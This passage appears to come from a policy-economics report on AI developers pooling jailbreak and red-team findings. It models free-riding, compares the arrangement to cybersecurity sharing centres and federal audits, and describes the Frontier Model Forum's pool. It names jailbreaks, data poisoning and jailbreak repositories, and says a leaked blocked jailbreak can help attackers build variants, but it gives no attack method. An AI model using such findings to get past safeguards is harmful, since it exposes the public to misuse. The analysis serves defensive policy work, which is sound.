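| 1 | 0.58 | 90% | 63.0 | 97.5% | 46.9 |

Free-riding and refusing to pool both do the most damage where findings transfer best. At a transferability of 0.25, free-riding adds only 4.4 to the lowest possible cost, and pooling still saves 39.5.

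### Competitive gain and harm to outsiders

Now suppose that a developer that finds the flaw and keeps quiet protects itself and also wins business worth 100 from its rivals. This raises the value of finding the flaw from 100 to 200, so each developer buys ln(200/10) = 3.00 units of search, and coverage without a pool is 95 percent. The rivals lose the 100 that the developer gains, so this transfer does not change the total cost. The four developers spend 119.8 on search and have expected losses of 20, for a total of 139.8. Compared with developers who search only to protect themselves, they spend 27.7 more to prevent 20 of losses, and the difference of 7.7 is the wasteful search Hirshleifer described.

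Pooling removes the competitive gain, lowers coverage from 95 to 90 percent, and cuts the total cost from 139.8 to 63.0. In this case, the saving is worth more than the lost protection.

That changes if much of the damage falls on outsiders. Suppose each missed flaw also does 900 of harm to third parties, which the developers ignore when they decide how much to search. They choose the same coverage as before, but each flaw they miss now does ten times as much total harm.

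| Arrangement (full transfer in the pool) | Coverage | Total cost without third-party harm | Total cost with third-party harm of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, competitive gain of 100 | 95% | 139.8 | 319.8 |
| No pool, no competitive gain | 90% | 132.1 | 492.1 |
| Pool | 90% | 63.0 | 423.0 |
| Best possible | 97.5%, or 99.75% with the harm | 46.9 | 69.9 |

With a competitive gain of 100, pooling is now the worse arrangement, at 423.0 with the pool against 319.8 without it. Without the pool, developers search partly to hurt one another, which incidentally benefits outsiders. If there is no competitive gain, pooling is better, at 423.0 against 492.1, because it saves search costs without changing coverage. The result therefore depends on whether developers search for jailbreaks to get ahead of rivals. If they do, and the gain is 100, pooling becomes worse once third-party harm passes about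 384 per developer.

All of these results are far from the best possible, and forbidding pools would be an indirect way to improve them. If the law made each developer pay for the harm to outsiders, a missed flaw would cost it 1,000, pooled coverage would rise to 99 percent, and the total cost would be 86.1.

### Penalties, shared tools and unequal members

A disclosure penalty also reduces search. Outside a pool, a developer can repair a flaw quietly. Suppose that inside one, customers hear about the flaw and the developer loses 50. Finding the flaw still saves it 100, for a net gain of 50, so it searches until c = 50·e^(−X), and coverage falls to 80 percent. If the lost customers simply move between the four developers, the total cost is 96.1, still less than the 132.1 without a pool. With third-party harm of 900, the total is 816.1, compared with 492.1 without a pool. A pool whose members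 are afraid of what they might find can thus do more harm than no pool, even when nobody was searching for competitive gain. Leaving the developer's name out of the report would remove most of the penalty.

Firms may react more to bad news about their rivals than to their own exposure. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent after the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million withheld reports of medical device problems in 2019. The fall was due mainly to what firms learned about competitors' products, and less to losing the ability to withhold their own reports. Device innovation differs from red-teaming, so the figure can't be used to estimate the disclosure penalty among AI developers, but it is a reason not to assume that disclosure changes effort only through embarrassment.

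Members of a pool can share their tools as well as their findings. If shared test software halves the cost of search to 5, pooled coverage rises to 95 percent, the level that competitive gain produced without a pool. The developers now spend 15.0 on search to reach that level, instead of 119.8. Even with third-party harm of 900, the total cost is 215.0, less than the 319.8 for developers competing in isolation. By these numbers, a pool that shares only jailbreaks gives up an easy improvement.

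Real developers differ in size. Suppose one would lose 200 from a missed flaw and another would lose 50. Alone, they choose coverage of 95 and 80 percent. In a pool with full transfer, the larger one wants 3.00 units of search in total and the smaller one only 1.61, so the larger does all the searching. The smaller one stops searching once transferability passes about 0.54. With full transfer, its costs drop from 26.1 to 2.5, while the larger developer's costs stay at 40.0, the same as alone. The pool lowers their combined costs, but the larger developer has no reason to join unless the smaller one pays it or brings findings of its own.

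### Finding flaws and fixing them

Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of people's contributions. For best-shot goods, only the largest contribution counts, and for weakest-link goods, only the smallest does. The economist Hal Varian applied this distinction to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), using the example of a city defended by walls. If the city has several walls and an enemy must get over the highest, its safety depends on the best builder. If it has one wall and the enemy can cross at the lowest point, its safety depends on the laziest builder. In an intermediate case, which Varian called total effort, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's work.

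Finding a transferable flaw is close to a best-shot game, because one developer's discovery of a jailbreak serves everyone in the pool and a second discovery adds nothing. But until someone finds it, each hour of search by any developer raises the chance of discovery, so the worked model with full transfer is a total-effort game. The difference matters little for incentives. Varian showed that in both games the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride, as the larger developer's partner did above. He also showed that adding identical participants leaves total effort unchanged, although the ideal effort rises. A pool of 20 identical developers would still reach 90 percent coverage, but the best possible would be 99.5 percent.

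The developer with the most at stake may not be the one that can search at the lowest cost. Suppose the smaller developer in the example can search for 5 per unit instead of 10. The larger developer still has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, 20 against 10, so it does all the searching, at twice the smaller one's cost per unit, and the total cost is 42.5. If it paid the smaller developer to do the ideal amount of search, the total would be 24.6.

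Varian found that total effort is the same or lower when participants move in turn than when they move at the same time, because whoever goes first can commit to doing nothing. Suppose the larger developer would lose 150 instead of 200, both developers pay 10 per unit, and the larger one can announce beforehand that it will run no red team. If the smaller developer believes the announcement, it will search until coverage is 80 percent, which leaves the larger one with an expected loss of 30. If the larger developer did the search itself, its search costs and remaining expected loss would total 37.1. It therefore makes the announcement, and both end up with coverage of 80 percent instead of 93.

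Fixing works differently, because only a model's developer can repair it. Repair is a weakest-link good when an attacker can choose among models. The public's protection then depends on the least protected model, because a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one that will answer. This doesn't apply to attacks on a particular service. A thief who wants the data held by one company's assistant must break that assistant, however weak the others are.

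Suppose all four developers lose 100 whenever an attacker gets through the weakest model, perhaps because the public turns against all of them, and each can buy repair work on the same terms as search. No developer will buy more protection than the least careful one has, since the extra would be wasted. If the four are identical, each is willing to match the others up to 90 percent protection, which is also the best level for the group, so free-riding does no harm. But every lower level is also an equilibrium, including no repairs at all. A pool could help simply by giving its members a common target.

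If one developer's repairs cost 40 per unit instead of 10, it stops at 60 percent and the other three stop there too. The best level would be 82.5 percent. The other three would gain by paying for some of the fourth's repairs, which they might do to protect themselves, though never out of fairness to a competitor. Varian noted that adding members with varying costs makes a system more reliable under total effort but less reliable under weakest-link. A larger pool will probably find more flaws but still depend on its slowest member to fix them. The weakest link may also be a developer outside the pool, or a downloaded model that people can run without any repair.

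Different rules of liability suit the two tasks. Varian found that under total effort, charging the participant with the lowest costs for everyone's losses is enough. This fails for a weakest-link good, which needs every developer to do its part, because a developer sure of full compensation has no reason to do so. He recommended a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it must pay. For jailbreaks, the standard might be a deadline for installing a repair after the pool sends out a finding.

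Laboratory evidence fits the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under each rule. Free-riding was least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods. The subjects were not AI companies, but the result suggests that free-riding would be a bigger problem for a pool in finding flaws than in repairing them.

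### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that independent searches catch different flaws. It treats one developer's search as a substitute for another's, but in practice a red team strong in chemistry and one strong in computer security may find few of the same flaws. Suppose there are four kinds of flaw, each threatening every developer with a loss of 25, and each developer can find only one kind, different from the kinds its rivals can find. Without a pool, each developer buys 0.92 units of search and gets 60 percent coverage against the kind it can find and none against the others, for a total cost of 376.7. With a pool, each still buys the same amount of search, because no rival's findings replace its own, and every developer gets 60 percent coverage against all four kinds. The total cost falls to 196.7.

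The developers still search too little, because each ignores what its specialty is worth to the other three. The best level is 90 percent coverage against each kind, for a total of 132.1. This is the underinvestment Arrow described, and it occurs here without any fall in effort. So if members kept up their spending after joining a pool, that would show they were not cutting back in response to it, but not that they were searching enough.

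The model also lets developers buy search in any small amount, whereas serious red-teaming has large upfront costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. If upfront costs make search an all-or-nothing decision, a larger pool can be less safe. Suppose a search costs 20, always finds the flaw, and protects everyone, while a missed flaw costs each developer 100. A lone developer will always search. Two developers who cannot coordinate will each sometimes leave the search to the other. Each is indifferent between searching and not searching when the other has a 20 percent chance of not searching, so the chance that neither searches is 4 percent. With four developers, the chance that nobody searches is about 12 percent, and it approaches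 20 percent as the pool grows. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about organizations that assign several people to a task any one of them could do. A pool can avoid the problem by deciding in advance who will search for what.

Attackers in the worked model do not respond to anything. Varian sketched a version in which they do. If the defender has the better ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender works just hard enough to keep it that way. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender has to work as hard as it can. A pool that made defense cheaper could move a developer from the second situation to the first. The figures above leave out this gain, but they also leave out losses from leaks, slow repairs and members who hide what they find. Economists have studied some of these problems in models of cybersecurity information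 sharing.

The developers also don't choose how fast to build new AI systems. Several models of AI races include that choice, but they tend to assume that safety improves on its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate regardless of what the firms learn.

### Formal work on AI developers and safety knowledge

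Recent formal papers cover some of this ground, though they mostly address questions other than how much a member of a pool will search. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not paid for all the benefit, which is Arrow's problem again. The businesses generally invest more than would maximize their joint profit, because a safer model lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from competitors. In this respect the extra investment resembles search for competitive gain. Tsoy considered everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

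Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, examined a different kind of free-riding. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the rival also learns about its own. When private testing is poor and the systems carry identical risks, each firm may wait for the other to experiment on the public, even though the two would earn more in total by releasing early. When testing is good, the advantage of being first can instead make firms release too soon. Similarity between the systems acts like transferability in the worked model, but Choi and colleagues found that it also makes a rush to release more likely, because a firm gains most by being first when its rival's system is likely to be safe too.

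The closest formal treatment of sharing itself is *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), by Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China. The paper considers a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced models, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it is more likely to keep quiet.

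In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that it faces an advanced one. If the rival never reacted to warnings, all kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, so 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced ones and the rival would want to react. If it always reacted, many advanced laboratories would stay silent. With a moderate reward for warning, only 44 percent of warnings would then come from them, and the rival would not want to react. The rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings, just often enough to keep the advanced laboratories' share of warnings at 60 percent.

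As a result, a bigger reward for disclosure brings more warnings but also makes the rival speed up after a larger share of them. In the table below, the laboratory's return from warning includes both the reward and its own benefit from better defenses.

| Return from a public warning | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
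|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.475 (the safest level) | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel as well | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

*The shares are of laboratories that have found evidence of a dangerous capability.*

Ding proved that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model if the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. The laboratory would share in the damage from an accident, so it warns only when the benefit of better defenses outweighs the danger from a faster rival. The proof assumes that the laboratory has no other motive. Publicity counts as a reward, so a company that warns partly to advertise its model may do so when silence would be safer.

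The confidential channel makes by far the largest difference. It reaches somewhat fewer defenders, but the rival never hears of the report. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose this channel, and risk falls more than six times as much as it does with public warnings alone.

A pool of developers is confidential in a different sense, because it keeps findings from the public but shares them with the rivals whose reaction worried Ding. Sharing a finding about a dangerous capability with the pool may therefore set off a race much as a public warning would, and telling only the defenders who can act on it looks safer. Developers pool jailbreaks mainly to protect their own systems, but the rival in Ding's model can't use the warning that way. A jailbreak also usually reveals less about how far ahead its finder is, so the worked model's case for sharing jailbreaks holds up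 better against Ding's objection than a case for sharing dangerous capabilities would.

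## Cybersecurity information sharing: predictions and results

Companies that defend computer networks have had their own pools since the late 1990s. Their experience, mostly in the United States, is the longest available record of whether members share what they know and whether they cut back on their own work.

### The sharing centers and the 2015 Act

In May 1998 a presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone companies, to set up information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. An ISAC is a private body whose members tell one another about break-ins, failed attacks and ways to prevent attacks. The government also uses it to pass on warnings. In January 2001 nineteen technology companies announced an ISAC for their industry.

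Joining an ISAC and reporting incidents to it were both voluntary. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48 percent said they told nobody.

Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. To qualify, they must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

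The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. A jailbreak arguably fits if a model's safeguards count as security controls. A dangerous capability fits less well, because a model can have one even if nobody has defeated a security control. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add new ones, such as a definition for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a competitor's outputs.

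The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) gave its end date as January 30, 2026. A later extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). On December 8 the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Bureaucracy Times counts two lapses in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), while Matishak writes of "a handful". Industry groups want the protections to last until 2035, but Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to limit the government's contacts with social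 media companies.

The lapses were an accidental test of how much the legal protection matters. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have kept new organizations from starting. Companies that already shared had presumably resolved their legal concerns, so the Act may matter more for getting companies to start sharing than for keeping them sharing.

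### When sharing replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon and colleagues modeled two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting a set of data and pass a fixed fraction of what they learn to each other. In the simplest version, a firm benefits as much from a dollar of its partner's spending that reaches it through sharing as from a dollar of its own. The worked model of four developers rests on the same assumption. In both cases, each firm cuts its spending by the amount it receives, so security does not change.

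Suppose two firms would each spend 10 alone, and both share half of what they learn. Each then spends 6.67, because its own 6.67 plus half of its partner's 6.67 is 10. If one firm stops sharing, its partner goes back to spending 10. The firm that stopped still receives half of what its partner learns, so it spends only 5. If both stop, each spends 10 again.

Two firms both gain if they share security information, but each gains more if it receives information without giving any. Gordon and colleagues proved that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing unless they are given an incentive. They assumed that a firm neither gains nor loses from a break-in at its partner, so the result doesn't depend on rivalry. A firm withholds information because a partner that knows less will spend more on security, which benefits the firm. Real competitors also have a competitive reason to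 withhold it.

In the more general version, shared information does not have to be a perfect substitute for a firm's own work. Spending still falls or stays the same, but security can rise or fall. A firm stops spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by a dollar. If that dollar would remove 10 percent of the remaining risk, the firm stops with an expected loss of $10, and if it would remove 20 percent, the firm stops at $5. Sharing therefore makes a firm safer if one more dollar would remove a larger fraction of the remaining risk at the new stopping point than at the old one.

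In one of their examples, the chance of a break-in is

1 / ((own spending + 1) × (spending shared by the partner + 1)).

If a break-in costs 100, a firm on its own spends 9 on security and faces a 10 percent chance of one. Two identical firms that share everything spend 3.64 each, less than half as much, and the chance falls to 4.6 percent. They still spend too little. Spending 4.85 each would be best for the two together and would lower the chance to 2.9 percent.

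The other example has the opposite result. Each unit of spending removes a larger fraction of the risk than the unit before, so a firm that cuts back gives up its most effective spending. When the partner begins to share, the firm reduces its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than its expected losses increase.

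A red team that tries the easiest attacks first resembles the first example, so a pool should make its members safer. A team that has to build expertise in virology before it can find anything is closer to the second example. In that case, developers might join a pool and become slightly less safe without having any reason to regret joining, although third parties would have reason to regret that they joined.

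Members of a pool also differ in how useful their information is to others. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which one firm would spend 10 alone and shares a quarter of what it learns, while the other would spend 8 alone and shares half. When they share, the first spends 6.86 and the second 6.29. (The article prints 6.99 for the first firm, which doesn't fit its equations.) The best amounts would be 6.41 and 8.45, so the first firm spends a little too much and the second far too little. By this reasoning, a pool of AI developers should ask for the most red-teaming from members whose findings are most useful to the others, rather than simply asking every member for a bigger budget.

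### When sharing encourages spending

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, when one firm shares more or invests more in security, the other responds by doing more of both, so the firms' choices are what economists call strategic complements. In the simplest model of Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, one firm's spending substitutes for the other's.

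The difference comes mainly from Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that customers trust a firm more, and buy more from it, when they know that a competitor is sharing security information with it. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest and share, and then set their prices. Sharing increases demand for the competitor's product, so the competitor raises its price, which lets the sharing firm charge more too. But leaked news of a firm's own break-ins drives customers away, so the firms share some information but never all of it.

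The model also predicts that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then gain most from softening price competition. It predicts that firms share and invest more when they join a pool one after another than when they decide at the same time. When efforts are complements, the first mover does more because it expects the second to follow. Varian, by contrast, found that total effort is lower when decisions are sequential.

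These results depend on a competitor's sharing increasing a firm's sales. Without that effect, the only symmetric outcome in the model would be no sharing at all, as in Gordon and colleagues. Customers also pay for part of the firms' gain. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the higher profits when firms join one after another to tacit collusion, which is a reason for antitrust authorities to be careful about the protection they grant to pools.

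They also assumed that information from a competitor makes each additional unit of a firm's own security cheaper. Gordon and colleagues had considered a similar case in a footnote, where shared information makes a firm's own spending more productive. They accepted that spending would then rise, but called the case unrealistic. It is realistic enough for red-teaming, because a jailbreak from another developer gives a red team a starting point for finding variants, and shared test software makes every later search cheaper.

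Even then, a developer can spend less while searching more, as happened in the worked model when the cost of search fell by half. The two articles disagree less than they seem to for a similar reason. Gordon and colleagues measured spending, while Gal-Or and Ghose note that their "investment" can mean the level of security a firm attains, which sharing lets it reach at lower cost.

*Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) adds the size of the attack and the interdependence of the firms. In the model, sharing and security investment both rise and then fall as the attack grows, presumably because a small attack is not worth much defense and a large enough one makes defense a poor investment. Both also rise with interdependence, and Hausken's example of an interdependent industry is American telecommunications. AI developers are interdependent to the extent that a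 disaster at one would lead to regulation of all of them or public anger at all of them.

Firms in Hausken's model free-ride when unregulated. If a planner controls only sharing or only investment, they still free-ride on the other. When defense is efficient, the best arrangement in the model is for the planner to set both before the firms act. A rule requiring AI developers to share their red-team findings would thus not determine how much effort they put into red-teaming.

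### What auditors found on the government's platform

The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving threat information. The department opened that system, Automated Indicator Sharing, in March 2016. It sends participants a free, machine-readable feed of threat indicators, typically the internet address of a server that attackers use or the sender's address on fraudulent emails. The department's inspector general has audited the system every two years. The figures below come from two of the inspector general's reports, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) and *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

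| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | almost 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

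Only 2 of the 188 participants contributed any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. The rest only received them. This is close to the prediction that firms share nothing without an incentive, but strategic withholding is only one possible explanation, because contributing was also difficult. Some participants had incompatible file formats or did not know how to send data back, and the program had no dedicated staff to help them. Its manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

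The totals depended on a few large contributors. The collapse in 2022 came mostly from one federal agency that stopped sharing indicators, after having supplied about 9 million. The recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal collection.

The volume of sharing is a poor measure of its value. The 2018 total counts indicators twice if they went to both federal agencies and private companies, and only about 408,000 went to private companies. DHS OIG (2022) audited 2019 and 2020 and could not confirm the reported 12 million because the agency in charge supplied contradictory and incomplete records.

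Participants' opinions of the feed were mixed. Of the 17 the auditors interviewed for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to act, and 5 called the program effective or helpful. A company given only an internet address cannot know why it is dangerous or whether attackers still use it. Participants also complained about false alarms, some about addresses that turned out to be harmless. Participants interviewed for the 2025 report were happier, but only 10 of the 135 the auditors approached had replied, and those who find a service useful are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

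The government spends about $1 million a month on the system. GAO (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, was more favorable about the Act as a whole and concluded that it had contributed positively to sharing. Both findings can be true because companies also exchange information directly, through ISACs and through other government programs, and the Act can help those exchanges even if its best-known system disappoints.

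The audits count participants and indicators, but not what participants spend on their own security. They therefore support the prediction that members will hold back information, but provide little evidence on whether members free-ride by doing less security work themselves when they receive it. A company that got vague indicators and many false alarms would have been unwise to cut its security budget because of them. Gordon and colleagues complained in 2003 that the evidence on sharing organizations was largely anecdotal, and these audits do not improve the evidence on spending.

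### What got participants to contribute

In January 2016, the White House told federal agencies to participate actively and set aside the necessary resources, but this did not achieve much. Few participants contributed in the next two years, and the number of federal participants later fell from 52 to 18. Most private participants also contributed nothing, even though the system's rules let them withhold their names from other federal bodies, which should have reduced any disclosure penalty.

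Participants contributed a lot when each contribution required no separate decision. The platform behind the 2024 recovery collects data from its customers and passes their indicators to the government's system. After the platform joined, each new customer report could reach other participants without anyone at the customer formatting a file or asking a lawyer. In a similar Department of Energy program, devices at the edge of companies' networks gather indicators and share them with the industry.

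Automation reduces the effort of sharing and the risk of forgetting, but it doesn't stop a member from deliberately withholding information. Gordon and colleagues proposed a financial remedy. The pool would charge each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses they would expect if everyone shared and spent the ideal amount. A member that behaved ideally would break even on average. One that withheld a useful warning would pay for the resulting damage, so its interest would match the group's.

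The scheme needs somebody who can measure every member's losses and calculate the ideal, which is difficult even in banking. For AI, it would also miss the most important losses, those that fall on third parties, unless the pool charged its members for them too. Gordon and colleagues mention simpler possibilities, including subsidies tied to how much a member shares, and warn that a badly designed payment could encourage break-ins. Similarly, a pool that paid for each jailbreak would encourage members to submit the same trick many times in different wordings.

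### What carries over to AI developers

An obvious difference is the number of members. In a system with 300 participants, nobody notices one more that only receives information. The handful of companies in the AI developers' pool can see who contributes and can stop sharing with a member that does not. In the example of the two firms that share half of what they learn, a firm that stops sharing saves 1.67 at first. If its partner then stops for good, the firm pays 3.33 more in every later round. On average, the firm loses more than it saves as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three.

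This works only if the other members can tell when one is holding back. They can count the jailbreaks a developer shares but cannot easily detect any it withholds. The experience of Automated Indicator Sharing shows the risk of relying on counts. It also shows the risk of small pools, which can lose most of their information when one member leaves. If two or three developers do most of the serious red-teaming, a pool of AI developers could lose most of its findings in the same way.

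Quality should be less of a problem for jailbreaks than for internet addresses, because a developer that receives a jailbreak can quickly test it on its own model. Attack methods also overlap a great deal between AI models, whereas an attack on a power company's control systems may have little relevance to a bank. As in the worked model, this overlap makes sharing more useful but also strengthens the motive to free-ride.

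Companies also obtain indicators and red-team findings in different ways. A company collects indicators when it is attacked, so sharing them takes little extra work, yet most participants still did not share them. A red-team finding may take weeks of paid work. Jailbreaks that a developer notices while monitoring real users are more like indicators, and developers could automate the sharing of those much as the cybersecurity platform did. Developers would still need some other incentive to share their red-team findings.

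The customer effect in Gal-Or and Ghose probably applies to only some findings. A business that lets an AI assistant handle its documents wants protection against attackers who trick the assistant into leaking them, so it may well prefer a developer that belongs to a pool for sharing findings. But the business gains nothing directly from a safeguard that stops strangers from getting help with a weapon. Developers cannot count on customers to reward them for sharing findings of this second kind, in which third parties have the most at stake.

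Finally, an AI developer can rarely fix a flaw as completely as a software company can. A patch can remove a programming error from every computer that installs it. A developer can usually block a particular jailbreak, but a different wording may still exploit the underlying weakness. A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak therefore still has to search for variants and test its repair. That makes shared findings more of a complement to a developer's own work and less of a substitute for it, so free-riding should be weaker than the worked model suggests.

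Incomplete repairs also make leaks more harmful, because an attacker who obtains a blocked jailbreak may learn how to build the next one. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a 2003 leak in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, the US government-sponsored reporting center, and posted details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. That year, a security firm cut ties with CERT, saying the center had passed the firm's findings to potential competitors.

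Tighter secrecy is expensive. The Department of Homeland Security long ran a separate service for classified indicators, which required people at private companies to hold security clearances. It closed the service in December 2023, after concluding that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their results justified. AI developers that want a more secret tier for their hardest jailbreaks would need fewer people and no government clearances, but they would have to decide which findings justify the extra expense.

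## The Frontier Model Forum's pool, 2025 to 2026

The AI developers' pool is much smaller than the government's feed of threat indicators, and outsiders can see much less of it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to share information about AI risks securely. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six companies were still the only members in June 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

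### What members share

The Forum began with a cautious trial in which it arranged briefings on work that members had chosen to publish, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and helped to notify researchers at the other companies. A member loses almost nothing by sharing such work, because publishing a jailbreak already gives up any advantage from keeping it secret. The March 2025 agreement also covers findings that a member has no plans to publish.

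The agreement covers three categories of information, and members' incentives to share differ among them. Threats include the identity of possible attackers and the technical traces they leave. Sharing these reveals little about the developer, and the attackers usually threaten other developers too. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. Disclosing a vulnerability can embarrass the developer whose model has it, and a developer that has already fixed it can gain an advantage by keeping it secret. Capabilities of concern include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own. Reporting one of these may show rivals how advanced an unreleased model is.

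The Frontier Model Forum limits sharing in all three categories to serious risks to national security and public safety, which presumably excludes a trick that makes a shop's chatbot give discounts.

The Forum has described only in outline how findings are shared. It built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, and it tries to connect the teams that build safeguards at each company. In its published accounts, it has not specified whether every finding goes to all six members, how quickly it gets there, or whether the sender can remove the name of the affected model. Removing the name made a large difference in the worked model of four developers, because fear of losing customers reduced search.

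In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged safety protocols, vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful than a single jailbreak because a developer can run all of it against each new version of its model and see which attacks still work. Members had also used the pool to prepare guidance on dual-use prompts (questions that a scientist and a weapon-maker might both ask) and datasets for testing how models answer them. This shared test material reduces the work needed for later searches, as the shared software does in the worked model.

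The February update also announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this. It also hoped to open channels to governments and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Rules for taking and for giving

The Frontier Model Forum's May issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), gives the fullest account of the pool's rules. It lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all of which concern safety or security. For example, a recipient may use a finding to improve its safeguards, design tests, train a model to close a known safety gap, or look for the same flaw in its own systems. A developer that learns through the pool that a rival's model is easy to jailbreak may not use this in a sales pitch.

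The published rules for contributing are much looser. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the arrangement to a House subcommittee as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's announcement, update and brief mention no duty to contribute, no minimum number of findings, and no penalty for a member that takes without giving, and they give no count of contributions. The private contract may include other terms, but as described, it controls what members do with findings and does not require them to supply any.

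The worked model assumed that a pool removes the competitive gain because members must share what they find. In a voluntary pool, a developer that finds a jailbreak affecting only its rivals can keep quiet, win their customers, and still receive everything the others send. The limits on use do not prevent this, because they apply to findings received from others. The pool should therefore work best for findings that give their discoverer no commercial advantage, and it may do little to reduce wasteful search, in Hirshleifer's sense, for findings that do.

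The six developers have nevertheless shared some information, which Gordon and colleagues would not expect without an incentive. They may share a moderate amount because they fear that the others would otherwise stop sharing with them, or that a disaster at one company would bring regulation on all of them, but neither fear gives a member much reason to share its best findings.

The Forum's brief focuses mostly on trust. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss to competitors. Confidentiality helps with the first two fears but not the third, since the competitors are the ones receiving the information. The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a law requires a company to tell a government about a serious event. It argues that if joining a pool triggered such duties,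 companies would sensibly limit what they shared. The same month, the Forum told a government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

That separation probably encourages candor, but it also prevents anyone outside the Forum from checking whether members contribute. Meserole advised Congress to judge information channels by how useful their contents are, not by volume, and the record of the government's indicator feed supports his advice. Still, without any figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the pool is selective or nearly empty.

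### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors receive scrutiny under American antitrust law because they can raise prices or restrict what customers can buy. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Exchanging jailbreaks to repair models would probably pass that test. An agreement to delay the release of a dangerous model is legally riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit output, and public safety has been a weak defense in such cases, according to Just Security.

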